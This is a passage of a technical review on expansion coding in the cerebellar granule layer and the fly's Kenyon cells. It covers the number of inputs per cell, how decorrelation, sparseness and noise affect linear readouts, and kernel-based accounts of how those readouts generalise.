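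Marr also saw that a fixed threshold would fail, as it does for the Kenyon cells. He assumed that anywhere from 20 to 2,000 of the 7,000 fibres might be active. If there were 200,000 granule cells with four inputs each, and one active input could fire a cell, 20 active fibres would activate about 2,300 cells, but 2,000 would activate about 148,000. If a cell needed all four inputs, 2,000 active fibres would activate about 1,300 cells, but 20 would activate none. To keep the number of active cells in the low thousands, the threshold has to rise from one input to four as more fibres become active, and Marr proposed that the Golgi cells adjust it.

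Albus based his theory of the circuit on the perceptron, a readout that raises or lowers the weights of its active inputs after each error. He considered the simple perceptron "hopelessly inadequate" for patterns as complex as those in the nervous system, and proposed putting a decoder in front of it. A full decoder would give every input pattern its own cell, as the four-unit layer did for exclusive-or, but the number of cells would double with each added input. In Albus's theory, the granule layer is a feasible approximation of a full decoder, and should increase both the number of patterns a Purkinje cell can tell apart and the speed at which it learns them.

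Marr expected the climbing fibre to strengthen the synapses of active parallel fibres, while Albus calculated that learning would be stable only if it mainly weakened them. *Marr and Albus Theories of the Cerebellum* (Albus, 1989) reports that experiments found weakening. Dopamine has a similar effect on the fly's Kenyon cell synapses.

### Why four inputs?

Granule cells have had about four inputs each since fish appeared, while each Purkinje cell has about 200,000. In *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017) asked why having so few inputs could be beneficial.

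One possible explanation for the number of inputs per cell is that it is just large enough to make duplicates unlikely. Two granule cells with identical inputs and equal weights are redundant. The 209,000 granule cells form about 22 billion pairs. If each cell draws three inputs at random from 7,000 fibres, there are about 57 billion possible combinations, and the chance that at least two cells have the same inputs is 32%. With four inputs there are 100 trillion combinations, and the chance falls to 0.02%. In the fly, 2,000 Kenyon cells drawing from 50 channels have a 12% chance of a duplicate with six inputs and 2% with seven. The smallest numbers of inputs that keep this chance below 5% are therefore four in the cerebellum and seven in the fly, close to what anatomists find.

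This match is suggestive, but a few duplicates among 209,000 cells would cost almost nothing. Partial overlap matters more, because two cells that share some of their inputs respond alike some of the time. The dimension of the code takes this into account. If all m units have the same variance, the definition in terms of eigenvalues reduces to

dim = m / [1 + (m − 1) × ⟨ρ²⟩],

where ⟨ρ²⟩ is the average squared correlation between two different units.

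#### The summed input

Consider first the sum of the inputs to each cell, before any threshold. If the inputs are independent and equally strong, the correlation between two cells is the number of inputs they share divided by c. Averaging its square over random wiring gives

⟨ρ²⟩ = (1/d) × [1 + (c − 1)²/(d − 1)].

As the number of cells grows, the dimension approaches d / [1 + (c − 1)²/(d − 1)]. It equals d when each cell has one input (c = 1), and it falls as c grows because two random cells share, on average, a fraction c/d of their inputs. At c = d, every cell computes the same sum and the dimension is 1. For the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells and 50 channels, the calculated dimension is 49 with one input per cell, 28 with seven and 4 with 25.

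One input per cell would be best by this formula alone, but such a layer only copies its inputs, and the threshold changes how different numbers of inputs rank.

#### The thresholded code

A threshold weakens partial correlations. With Gaussian inputs and a threshold that leaves 10% of the cells active, a correlation of 0.5 between two cells' summed inputs becomes 0.25 between their outputs, and 0.25 becomes 0.10, but a correlation of 1 stays at 1. If each cell has one input, two cells are either unrelated or identical, and the threshold cannot separate the identical ones. With four inputs per cell, cells that overlap usually share only one input, and the threshold removes most of the resulting similarity. The same equation gives the dimension of the thresholded code when it uses the correlations between the outputs instead of those between the sums.

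The equation also shows when extra cells stop helping. At f = 0.1, very weak correlations shrink to about 0.34 of their size, so their squares shrink to 0.117. For cells with many random weights of both signs, all correlations are weak and

dim ≈ 1 / (1/m + 0.117/d).

As m grows, the dimension approaches a ceiling of about 8.5 × d, reaching just over half of it at an expansion ratio of 10 and 85% at a ratio of 50. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that the dimension levels off at ratios of roughly 10 to 50 when f = 0.1. The ratios in the fly (40) and the rat (about 30) both fall in this range. With a denser code, the dimension levels off sooner and at a lower ceiling, about 2.5 × d when half of the cells are active.

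#### A fixed number of connections

Giving each cell more inputs also takes more space, because each input needs a dendrite and the granule layer is already densely packed. A fair comparison therefore fixes the total number of connections, so more inputs per cell means fewer cells. The table does this for the rat's 836,000 connections (209,000 cells with four inputs each) and 7,000 mossy fibres. It assumes independent Gaussian inputs, equal weights and a coding level of 0.1.

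| Inputs per cell (c) | Granule cells (m) | Dimension of the summed input | Dimension after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 836,000 | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 418,000 | 6,900 | 26,400 |
| 4 | 209,000 | 6,800 | 34,000 |
| 10 | 83,600 | 6,400 | 31,400 |
| 20 | 41,800 | 5,700 | 23,200 |

The dimension of the thresholded code peaks at five inputs per cell, and four inputs give 98% of the maximum. If the number of cells stayed at 209,000 instead, the dimension would keep rising until about 15 to 20 inputs per cell. Going from 4 to 20 inputs would increase it by about 23% but require five times as many connections.

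The fly has only 50 channels, so its Kenyon cells share many more inputs. With excitation alone, the same calculation for 14,000 connections peaks at three inputs per cell. If inhibition subtracts the average drive, which removes the correlation common to all cells, the peak moves to eight, and seven is almost as good. Broad inhibition like APL's may therefore be part of why seven inputs work well in the fly.

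Litwin-Kumar and colleagues concluded that the observed connectivity in both circuits is close to the one that maximises the dimension. But they found that dense wiring does better when the input synapses learn from a teaching signal. Their analysis also includes a signal-to-noise ratio for the readout, because a high dimension is of little use if noise produces most of it.

The optimum is broad, so these calculations fit four inputs well but would also have fitted six. They also assume that the mossy fibres are independent.

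### Losing information by sparsening too much

Billings and colleagues measured how much information the expansion preserves. Their model had 176 rosettes and 509 granule cells, each either active or silent, and a granule cell fired when about three quarters of its inputs were active. They presented one billion random input patterns, roughly the number of 30-millisecond events in a year, and calculated whether the granule code distinguished them.

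With one input per cell, the layer preserved the information over a wide range of activity but did not make the code any sparser. With 20 inputs and 30% of the rosettes active, the code was very sparse, but much of the information was lost because most patterns activated no granule cell at all. A cell fires only when at least 15 of its 20 inputs are active, which happens about four times in 100,000. With three inputs per cell, a pattern with the same share of active rosettes activates about 14 cells. When 80% of the rosettes were active, the 20-input network transmitted the information, but its code was no sparser than the input.

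Few inputs per cell, with a threshold that followed the level of input activity, gave the best compromise over the widest range. This supports Marr's account of the Golgi cells, although Billings and colleagues assumed noiseless transmission. A linear readout may also be unable to use the preserved information, so this result complements the calculation of dimension but doesn't replace it.

### Expansion, correlation and sparseness

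Mossy fibres that end close together probably often carry related signals, which makes real inputs harder to separate than independent ones. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation in feedforward networks*, included these correlations in a model of an 80-micrometre ball of tissue with about 180 rosettes and 480 granule cells. They varied the fraction of active rosettes, the distance over which neighbouring rosettes tended to be active together, and the number of inputs per granule cell.

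Each model cell summed its inputs, scaled so that full activation gave 4, then subtracted a threshold of 3 and output any positive remainder. A cell with four inputs therefore responded only when all four were active, and a cell with 16 inputs only when at least 13 were.

Cayco-Gajic and colleagues measured how fast a perceptron learned to sort 640 patterns into ten random classes. They counted the passes through the data until the error fell below a set level, took the reciprocal as the learning speed, and divided the speed with granule codes by the speed with raw rosette activity. Perceptron learning speed is a common measure because theorists have treated the Purkinje cell as a kind of perceptron since Albus, a line of work that Brunel, Hakim and Nadal (2025) review.

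Granule cells with two to five inputs sped up learning the most, by as much as eightfold when many rosettes were active and their activity was correlated. With the same number of granule cells but 16 inputs per cell, learning was slower than from the raw input without the expansion.

#### How they separated the three factors

A granule layer changes several properties of the input at once, and Cayco-Gajic and colleagues measured each of them.

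- Sparseness, meaning how unevenly activity is spread over the cells, was on average about the same with 4 and with 16 inputs. It also fell relative to the input as the rosettes became more correlated, while the learning advantage grew. It therefore could not explain the results.
- Total variance, the sum of the variances of all the cells, measures how much room the patterns occupy. It predicted the learning speed better than sparseness did, but it overestimated the performance of densely connected networks.
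- Population correlation measures how stretched out the cloud of patterns is. It depends on how large the square root of the biggest covariance eigenvalue is compared with the sum of all the square roots. It was much higher in densely connected networks.

In the model's equations, the total variance of the granule cells depends on how many inputs each one receives. With 80% of the rosettes independently active, 480 granule cells with four inputs each have four times the total variance of the 180 rosettes. With 16 inputs each, they have only 1.4 times as much, because a sum over many inputs stays closer to its average.

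To isolate the effect of correlation, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues shuffled the granule codes. They repeatedly picked a cell and two patterns at random and swapped the cell's activity between the patterns, until the population correlation matched that of the rosettes. Each cell kept the same set of activity values, so its mean and variance did not change, and neither did the sparseness of the code. Any difference in learning speed between the real and shuffled codes must therefore come from correlations.

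The shuffled codes supported fast learning at every number of inputs, including 16. Learning with the real codes was up to 20 times slower than with the shuffled codes in densely connected networks and up to four times faster in sparsely connected ones. In the sparsely connected networks, the threshold made granule cell activity less correlated than rosette activity, which never happened in networks without a threshold. Raising the threshold increased the decorrelation but reduced the total variance, so learning was poor with extremely sparse codes.

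This is good evidence that correlation matters independently of the other two factors. The case against sparseness is weaker, because no comparable manipulation changed sparseness and held everything else constant. The fixed learning rate complicates the result on total variance. Doubling every cell's activity has the same effect on a perceptron as quadrupling its learning rate, so part of the benefit may come from stronger signals rather than better separation. Dimension ignores overall scale, which may be one reason sparse codes do better on dimension than on learning speed.

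The fly experiments suggested that overlap matters more than sparseness. Whether this is also true in the cerebellum has become a more pressing question because, in some recordings, far more granule cells are active than Marr and Albus expected.

Cayco-Gajic and colleagues repeated the simulations with spiking cells and randomly timed input spikes. Learning was still up to four times faster with few inputs per cell, and densely connected networks still did worse than the raw input. With this noise, the advantage of few inputs was about half as large as in the noise-free model.

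This decorrelation will be difficult to measure in animals. In the model, it appeared only in the population measure, not in the average correlation between pairs of cells. When the inputs were strongly correlated, it appeared only if the sample included more than half of the cells.

### Mice with weakened granule cells

Most experiments that disturb the granule layer in living animals have reduced its activity. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues cite mice in which a genetic change blocked the output of about 90% of the granule cells. These mice had difficulty consolidating motor learning, which would fit a loss of coding space. In another study, a mutation that made granule cells fire more easily also impaired consolidation, as Cayco-Gajic and colleagues' model predicts for a lower threshold.

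Kita, Albergaria and colleagues (2021), in *GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation*, studied the synapse between mossy fibres and granule cells in mice that lack GluA4, a component of the receptors that carry fast excitation at this synapse. The current that a mossy fibre evoked in a granule cell fell by about 80%, from 76 to 13 picoamperes. The other synapses they tested, onto Golgi cells and Purkinje cells, worked normally.

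The granule cells partly compensated because they received less steady inhibition and more current through another type of receptor. Their spike output fell by only about half, but the spikes also came later. Kita and colleagues put these changes into the network model of Cayco-Gajic and colleagues. The granule code was about as sparse as before, but its total variance dropped sharply and the perceptron learned more slowly under every condition. With these changes, granule codes outperformed the raw input only when many rosettes were active and strongly correlated.

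The mice without GluA4 walked almost normally. Kita and colleagues then tested eyeblink conditioning, in which a flash of light precedes a puff of air to the eye and a normal mouse learns to close its eyelid before the puff arrives. The mice without GluA4 did not learn this over ten training sessions, although they blinked normally at the puff. They also failed to learn when a whisker vibration replaced the light, so poor vision cannot explain the result.

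Kita and colleagues suggest that walking activates enough mossy fibres to drive even weakened granule cells, while a light or a touch activates too few. The result shows that learning needs strong transmission through the granule layer, but the link to pattern separation is indirect. Eyeblink conditioning does not require a mouse to tell two similar stimuli apart, and too weak a signal to the Purkinje cells would prevent learning whether or not the codes overlapped. The mice also lacked GluA4 throughout the body, though the receptor is scarce outside the cerebellum. Comparing similar and dissimilar stimuli, as Lin and colleagues did in flies, would test the link more directly.

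### Decisions from overlapping evidence

Researchers have recently extended the theory beyond movement. In one task, a rodent feels puffs of air on its left and right whiskers for a few seconds, then licks towards the side that received more. Disturbing its Purkinje cells makes its choices less accurate. *Cerebellar microcircuits enable robust evidence-based decisions through cortico–cerebellar coupling* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulates how the cerebellum might contribute. Each model granule cell receives four random inputs from 60 mossy fibres, and Golgi cells inhibit the granule cells in a feedback loop. Two groups of Purkinje cells, one for each side, inhibit each other and accumulate the evidence.

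Bao and colleagues modelled left-right decisions with some mossy fibres responding to evidence for both sides, so the left and right input patterns overlapped. Most such models assume that separate cells carry the evidence for each side. Stronger Golgi inhibition left fewer granule cells active and made the two patterns less similar than in the mossy fibres, and the model discriminated better between the sides. Over a broad range of inhibition strengths, it was more accurate than a model of the cortex alone, which made errors even when the evidence was strong. A version that linked the cerebellum back to the cortex worked over a still wider range of settings, but its largest gains were smaller.

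The comparison with the cortex-only model does not isolate the granule layer's effect, because the cerebellar models also contain Purkinje cells that integrate evidence differently. Varying Golgi inhibition within one model is more informative. But a higher effective threshold makes the code both sparser and less correlated, so it is unclear from the simulation which change improved the decisions. The work of Cayco-Gajic and colleagues suggests that it was mainly the drop in correlation.

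Bao and colleagues predict that disturbing Golgi cells in real animals will impair choices mainly when the evidence for the two sides is correlated. If it impaired all choices equally, pattern separation would be an unlikely explanation for the cerebellum's role in the task.

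## Why a random expansion can make noise worse

An expansion can magnify the noise in its input, as in Marr's model of the granule layer. Many calculations in favour of expansion leave this effect out because they use noiseless inputs. But an animal never smells exactly the same odour twice, so a useful code must keep different versions of one stimulus close together and different stimuli apart. Babadi and Sompolinsky examined both requirements in one model.

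### Stimuli as clusters

The model has P stimuli, each represented by a cluster of input patterns around one central pattern. The central pattern is a random list of d zeros and ones, with both values equally likely. Noisy versions are made by flipping each entry with a fixed probability. A good layer would map all the versions in a cluster to nearly the same code.

Cluster size measures noise on the same scale before and after the expansion. It is the average number of entries in which a noisy version differs from the central pattern, divided by the number in which two unrelated patterns differ. A size of 0 means that all versions are identical, and a size of 1 means that nothing of the central pattern remains. Two unrelated inputs differ in half of their entries, so flipping a tenth of the entries gives a cluster size of 0.2. Two unrelated codes with coding level f differ in a fraction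 2f(1 − f) of their units, or 9.5% at f = 0.05. Without the division, a very sparse code would look stable because most of its units are silent for any given input.

Let Δ₀ be the cluster size at the input and Δ the cluster size in the expanded code. The expansion amplifies noise when Δ is larger than Δ₀.

### What random weights do to a cluster

With random weights, the output cluster size Δ is larger than the input cluster size Δ₀, and the gap widens as the code gets sparser. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Sompolinsky gave an example in which the cluster size grows from 0.2 to 0.6 after one random layer.

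The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the weights are Gaussian and that a unit is active when its drive exceeds a threshold T, measured in standard deviations of the drive. The central pattern and a noisy version give each unit two drives, whose correlation is 1 − Δ₀. The chance that one drive exceeds T and the other does not then gives

Δ = 1 / [2πf(1 − f)] × ∫₀^θ exp[−T² / (1 + cos φ)] dφ, where cos θ = 1 − Δ₀.

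| Coding level f | Δ when Δ₀ = 0.1 | Δ when Δ₀ = 0.2 | Δ when Δ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Sparse codes do worse because their active units are closer to the threshold. The average active unit is 0.80 standard deviations above the threshold when half of the units are active (f = 0.5), but only 0.34 above it at f = 0.01. Noise of 0.2 also shrinks each unit's expected drive to 80% of its value. At f = 0.01, this takes the average active unit from 2.67 to 2.13, which is below the threshold of 2.33. About 62% of the active units become inactive, and a similar number of new ones replace them. At f = 0.5, the average goes from 0.80 to 0.64, still well above the threshold of 0, and only 20% of the active units become inactive.

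Only 1.2% of all units in the sparse code switch on or off, compared with 20% in the half-active code. But the units that switch are a much larger share of the active set than in the half-active code, as Mao and Ryali point out in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, a set of seminar slides on the 2014 work.

For small noise, Δ grows with the square root of Δ₀, so the layer amplifies the faintest noise by the largest factor. Flipping one input entry in 200 (Δ₀ = 0.01) gives a cluster size of 0.12 at f = 0.05. The formula does not include m, the number of expanded units, so a wider layer is just as noisy as a narrow one with the same coding level.

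Stacking random layers amplifies the noise further. At f = 0.05, an input cluster size of 0.2 becomes 0.53 after one layer, 0.82 after two and 0.95 after three. Sompolinsky described this as an iterated map with an unstable fixed point at a cluster size of 0, where any noise grows, and a stable one at 1, so a deep enough stack of random layers loses the stimulus entirely.

### Weights matched to the clusters

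Random weights don't depend on which differences between inputs matter. Babadi and Sompolinsky also studied weights that reflect the cluster structure, which reduce the noise. Krüppel and Tetzlaff (2020), in *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity*, repeated the comparison with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 expanded units and 1,000 clusters. The coding level was 0.001, so each central pattern activated about ten units and each unit responded to one central pattern.

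For the matched weights, they first assigned each cluster μ a random sparse code r^μ, and then set the weight from input i to unit j to

w_ji = (100/d) × Σ_μ (s_i^μ − ½)(r_j^μ − f),

where s^μ is the central pattern of cluster μ, and the factor of 100 only sets the scale. This is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units on both sides are active together. A unit assigned to a cluster ends up with positive weights from the inputs that are on in its central pattern and negative weights from those that are off.

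Random weights amplified the noise at every level Krüppel and Tetzlaff tested, while matched weights reduced it up to an input cluster size of about 0.45.

The figure of 0.45 follows mainly from Krüppel and Tetzlaff's choice of threshold, which they set for each unit midway between its strongest and second strongest drive. If the drives are scaled so that a unit's own central pattern gives 1, unrelated patterns give random drives with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.03. The largest of 999 such drives is about 0.1, which puts the threshold at about 0.55. A noisy version of the unit's own pattern gives a drive of about 1 − Δ₀, which falls below the threshold once Δ₀ exceeds about 0.45. Nearly all of the right units stay active up to that noise level, and most of them become inactive together beyond it.

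With matched weights, a sparser code is more robust to noise. The drive to units that should be active is higher by 1 − Δ₀ than the drive to the others, and interference between the stored clusters spreads the drives by about √(f(1 − f)P/d). With as many clusters as inputs (P = d), this spread is 0.03 at f = 0.001 and 0.5 at f = 0.5. A spread of 0.5 would put many units on the wrong side of the threshold even without noise. The spread also grows with P, so matched weights lose their advantage if the layer stores too many clusters. In the lecture, Sompolinsky reported that stacked layers of matched weights eventually reduced the noise to zero from fairly high starting levels, even when the first layer increased it.

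#### Where do the weights come from?

Mao and Ryali object that the matched weights assume detailed knowledge of the input, including the centre of every cluster. They suggest that this knowledge is in some sense finer than class labels, which makes the matched layer's success less surprising.

Krüppel and Tetzlaff's main result is a partial answer. They started from random weights and let two local rules change the network while it received the stimuli. Each weight grew when its input and its expanded unit were active together, and slowly decayed otherwise. Each unit's threshold rose when its activity was above f and fell when it was below. The thresholds changed faster than the weights.

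The thresholds make each unit respond at first mainly to the pattern that drives it most. The first rule then strengthens the weights from the inputs that are on in that pattern, which raises the drive further. Each unit's weights eventually formed two groups, near 0.033 and near 0, and resembled the matched weights. The network reduced noise at levels up to about 0.6. It did better than the hand-set network because learning set lower thresholds, so a noisy pattern could still drive units above them.

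Lower thresholds also let more unrelated patterns activate a unit, so the best threshold depends on the noise. Krüppel and Tetzlaff therefore added a second phase that kept the weights fixed and adjusted the thresholds to the current noise. This extended the range to about 0.8. If the weights kept changing in this phase, very noisy stimuli gradually destroyed what the network had learned.

This training used the clean central patterns, so it does not fully meet the objection. When the network learned from noisy versions instead, about 24% of the units failed to settle on a single cluster at a noise level of 0.2, and above about 0.25 the network could no longer find the clusters. Every cluster also appeared equally often, and the coding level exactly matched the number of clusters. Krüppel and Tetzlaff acknowledge that a stimulus that appears much more often than the others could push a unit's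 threshold so high that even slight noise would silence it. Their work shows that a network can find the cluster structure without being given it, as long as its early inputs are fairly clean and balanced. A network without expansion could also learn the clusters, though less well.

Sompolinsky described another possible remedy that keeps the input weights random but adds connections among the expanded units. These connections store the codes of the central patterns as stable states. The activity settles into the nearest stable state, which removes much of the noise that the random weights added. He suggested that the mammalian olfactory cortex may work this way.

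### Noise and dimension in the readout

A random expansion that amplifies noise can still help a linear readout, because it also raises the dimension of the code. The two effects combine in a signal-to-noise ratio. Take the simple add-and-subtract readout again, with each unit's average activity removed first. Let V be the total variance of the code, which is the sum of its covariance eigenvalues. When a noisy version of a stored pattern arrives, its own term contributes about V × (1 − Δ) to the readout's sum. Each of the other patterns contributes a random term whose variance is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The squared signal divided by the total variance of these random terms is

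SNR = dimension × (1 − Δ)² / P.

The readout makes an error when the random terms outweigh the signal. If their sum is roughly Gaussian, this happens with probability

error = ½ erfc(√(SNR/2)),

where erfc is the complementary error function. The analysis of the fly and the cerebellum by Litwin-Kumar and colleagues judges wiring by a ratio of this kind.

With P = 100 stored patterns and a dimension of 900, the SNR without noise is 9 and the error is 0.13%. With Δ = 0.5, the SNR falls to 2.25 and the error rises to 6.7%. Doubling the dimension to 1,800 does not help if Δ also rises to 0.65, because the SNR is then 2.2. The SNR is proportional to (1 − Δ)², so the dimension has to grow very quickly to compensate as Δ approaches 1.

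The next table applies the ratio to a layer with 100 inputs, 4,000 expanded units and random Gaussian weights. It combines the noise formula above with the dimension of a thresholded code, taken from the granule-layer calculations. Dividing the product dimension × (1 − Δ)² by the number of patterns gives the SNR.

| Code | Dimension | Product when Δ₀ = 0.2 | Product when Δ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
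| Raw input | 100 | 64 | 25 |
| f = 0.5 | 230 | 80 | 26 |
| f = 0.1 | 690 | 180 | 43 |
| f = 0.05 | 1,260 | 280 | 52 |
| f = 0.01 | 3,100 | 420 | 45 |

Every expanded code has more noise than the input, but the readout does at least slightly better with each of them than with the raw input. The best coding level depends on the noise. The sparsest code in the table is best at Δ₀ = 0.2, while the code with f = 0.05 is better at Δ₀ = 0.5. This agrees with Sompolinsky's account, in which the readout error under random weights was high for very sparse codes, lowest at an intermediate coding level, and slowly rising for denser codes. Mao and Ryali similarly conclude that sparse random projections help a little and that matched weights are far more effective.

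The dimension column also shows the other weakness that Babadi and Sompolinsky identified. The codes still carry traces of the 100-dimensional input, so some pairs of clusters overlap more than chance would predict. This excess overlap lowers the dimension, which would be close to 4,000 if the central patterns had completely random codes. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 1,000 expanded units, Sompolinsky found that the 100 largest eigenvalues carried more variance than they would for random codes. Sparser codes have less excess overlap but more noise, so an intermediate coding level is best.

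Widening the layer has limited benefit for the same reason. At f = 0.05, the dimension cannot exceed about 1,800 at any width, and Δ does not depend on width. In the lecture, Sompolinsky reported that the error on noisy inputs stopped falling as the layer grew, for several ways of training the readout and for both random and matched weights. With noise-free inputs, a wider layer could still improve performance.

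### When few inputs per unit reduce noise

A small number of inputs per expanded unit gives the code a higher dimension, but when the inputs are Gaussian, the number has no effect on noise. The sum of several independent Gaussian inputs is also Gaussian, and the correlation between its clean and noisy values is the same as for a single input. Since Δ depends only on this correlation and on f, a unit with four inputs is exactly as noisy as one with 400 at the same f.

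Spike-count inputs can behave differently. Suppose each input is silent half the time and otherwise delivers a Poisson-distributed number of spikes with a mean of nine. A unit with two such inputs and a threshold of 14 spikes is active about a quarter of the time, mainly when both inputs are active. Noise silences it in 14% of the cases where both inputs are active and activates it in 7% of the cases where only one is, which gives Δ = 0.19. A unit that sums a very large number of such inputs, with its threshold set for the same coding level, has Δ = 0.30.

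Having few inputs helps here because the expected sums are 0, 9 and 18 spikes, so the threshold can be set in the gap between 9 and 18. With many inputs, the possible sums are too close together to leave a gap. The gap would be smaller, even for a unit with two inputs, if firing rates varied smoothly, so this benefit depends on the statistics of real mossy fibres or projection neurons. Units with few inputs and units with many inputs both amplify the noise, since Δ₀ is only about 0.10 in this example.

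### Discrimination and generalisation

The conflict between separating stimuli and keeping noisy versions of the same stimulus together is often described as a trade-off between discrimination and generalisation. Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analysed it in 2013 for units that mix two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, through random connections. They found that the coding level controls the trade-off: sparse codes discriminate better between similar combinations, while denser codes give more consistent responses to noisy versions of the same combination. The best level depended on the task, but it was close to 0.1 in all the realistic situations they considered. Parnas and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why the fly's Kenyon cell code is sparse but not extremely sparse.

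The trade-off would probably look different with a better readout than the simple one on which the signal-to-noise ratio is based. Mao and Ryali argue that the key quantity is the margin, the distance between the plane that separates two classes and the closest pattern, and that cluster size and overlap measure it only indirectly. The readout has to classify the centre of each noisy cluster with enough margin to leave room for the patterns around it.

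Elizabeth Gardner calculated how much capacity a margin costs. For random patterns, the number of patterns that a readout can separate with margin κ, divided by the number of weights, is

1 / ∫_{−κ}^∞ (t + κ)² g(t) dt,

where g is the standard normal density and κ is in units of the typical size of the readout's weighted sum. With κ = 0 the result is 2, which is Cover's capacity. It drops to 0.96 with κ = 0.5 and to 0.52 with κ = 1. A layer with 2,000 independent units that could separate 4,000 patterns without any margin could therefore separate only about 1,900 with a margin of 0.5, and about 1,000 with a margin of 1.

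Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, extended Gardner's theory from single points to manifolds. A manifold is the continuous surface formed by the neural responses to one object seen from different angles and in different positions, and the readout has to put all of it on one side of the plane. Chung showed that the capacity depends on each manifold's effective radius and effective dimension. This suggests that the clustered model's noise, which is equally strong in all directions, is a special case, and that a layer could tolerate large variation in a few directions more easily than the same amount spread over many. Chung also found that GoogLeNet, a deep network trained to recognise images, transforms its object manifolds so that the capacity rises. Random layers in the clustered model increase the radius of each cluster, which by itself would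 lower the capacity.

### Learning from wrong labels

A random expansion can help when the noise is in the labels rather than the inputs, even though it scatters similar inputs. Steinberg, Advani and Sompolinsky (2020), in *A new role for circuit expansion for learning in neural networks*, trained a "student" readout on labels from a "teacher" readout with 100 inputs. The teacher computed each label from a weighted sum of its inputs plus Gaussian noise. In the main simulations, the noise had a quarter of the weighted sum's standard deviation and reversed about 7.8% of the labels. No student can have a lower error than this on new examples with equally noisy labels.

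The student used maximum-margin training, which finds the separating plane with the largest margin. This works only if a plane can separate all the training examples, including the wrongly labelled ones. Without an expansion, the training set stopped being separable at about 600 examples. Steinberg and colleagues kept the student's original inputs and added units that received those inputs through random weights. With 400 extra units, the student could learn from up to about 3,500 examples, and with 900, up to about 7,500. The coding level of the extra units had little or no effect on these numbers.

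Sparsity did affect the student's error on new examples. With sparse units (f = 0.02), the error kept falling as the number of training examples grew, right up to the capacity. With dense units (f = 0.5), the error fell at first and then rose. Steinberg and colleagues also removed the extra units after training and tested the student using only its original 100 inputs. This slightly worsened the student trained with dense units but improved the one trained with sparse units, which then had the lowest error of all.

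The extra units help by fitting the wrong labels. A sparse code at f = 0.02 is only weakly related to the input, and two training examples share few active units. The student can therefore fit a wrong label by changing the weights of the few units active for that example, while the weights on the original inputs stay close to the teacher's. Dense units are more strongly related to the inputs, so their weights learn part of the teacher's rule, and removing the units loses that part.

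Steinberg and colleagues tested this explanation by adding units whose activity was drawn at random for each training example, regardless of the input. These units worked better than the random expansion, and the expansion came closer to matching them as its code became sparser. When the label noise was low, the best student was the smallest one that could fit all the examples. When the noise's standard deviation was more than about half that of the teacher's sum, adding units always helped.

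Mathematically, the extra units act much like slack variables, which let a maximum-margin learner misclassify some examples in exchange for a penalty. The extra units' contribution to an example's sum takes the place of its slack, and the two methods become identical in the limit of very many random units. A learner could therefore get much of the same benefit from slack variables, without any expansion. The result is more interesting for brains, where it gives a possible reason for growing neurons and synapses during learning and removing them later.

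The benefit also extended to a teacher whose rule was partly quadratic. A linear student cannot represent the quadratic part, so that part acts like label noise. But the benefit depended on the training method. When Steinberg and colleagues used logistic regression, which can learn from examples that no plane separates, the student without extra units did best across the range of settings they tried.

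## Which tasks a sparse code suits

Marr and Albus expected only a small share of granule cells to be active at any moment, but since about 2017 recordings have often found dense activity, both during movement and in response to sensory stimuli. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) cites such results from the groups of Knogler, Wagner and Giovannucci, among others. Some researchers have taken these findings as evidence against the idea that granule cells separate overlapping patterns. One alternative view is that each granule cell combines mossy fibres that carry similar signals, which makes the signal more reliable without recoding it.

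Xie and colleagues argue that dense activity is compatible with the classical theory, because that theory mainly considered one kind of task. In most models of the granule layer, the readout sorts random patterns into random categories. A cerebellum that helps control an arm has a different task, such as predicting where the hand will be a moment later. That prediction depends on only a few variables and changes smoothly with the position and speed of the joints. Xie and colleagues' theory covers both kinds of task and is based on the network's kernel.

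### The kernel

The kernel K(x, x′) measures the overlap of the expanded codes of two inputs:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) × Σ_j h_j(x) h_j(x′),

where h_j(x) is the activity of unit j. For a code of ones and zeros, it is the number of shared active units divided by m. If the weights are random and Gaussian, the inputs have length one and the layer is very wide, the kernel depends only on the similarity of the inputs, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. The table gives the share of one input's active units that are also active for the other.

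| Coding level f | Similarity 0 | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% | 56% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 13% | 38% | 54% |

Lowering f reduces the overlap for all pairs of inputs, but much more for dissimilar inputs than for similar ones, which makes the kernel sharper. A pair with similarity 0.9 shares only 1.3 times as many units as a pair with similarity 0.5 when f = 0.5, but more than four times as many when f = 0.01.

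The kernel determines how a readout generalises. *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (Dorrell and Latham, 2026) explains this with a single training example. Suppose the readout learns to output 1 for the input x₁, using the smallest weights that do so. These weights are proportional to the code of x₁, so the output for any other input x is K(x₁, x) / K(x₁, x₁), the share in the table. For an input with similarity 0.8, the output is 0.80 at f = 0.5 but only 0.38 at f = 0.01. The readout therefore generalises to a narrower range of inputs with a sparse code than with a dense one.

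The kernel also determines the two quantities that decided performance in the clustered model of noisy stimuli. The overlap between unrelated clusters depends on the kernel's slope at similarity 0, and the noise in the code depends on its value at the similarity between two noisy versions of one stimulus. At f = 0.1 the slope is 0.34, the factor by which the threshold shrinks weak correlations in the granule-layer calculation. Xie and colleagues show that for random categories in many dimensions, the slope and this value are enough to predict the error. With few underlying variables, pairs of inputs take every degree of similarity, so the whole kernel matters.

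### Random categories and smooth functions

Xie and colleagues simulated both kinds of task with fixed random input weights and a shared threshold that set f. They fitted the readout by least squares, so the results show the best a linear readout could do with the training examples.

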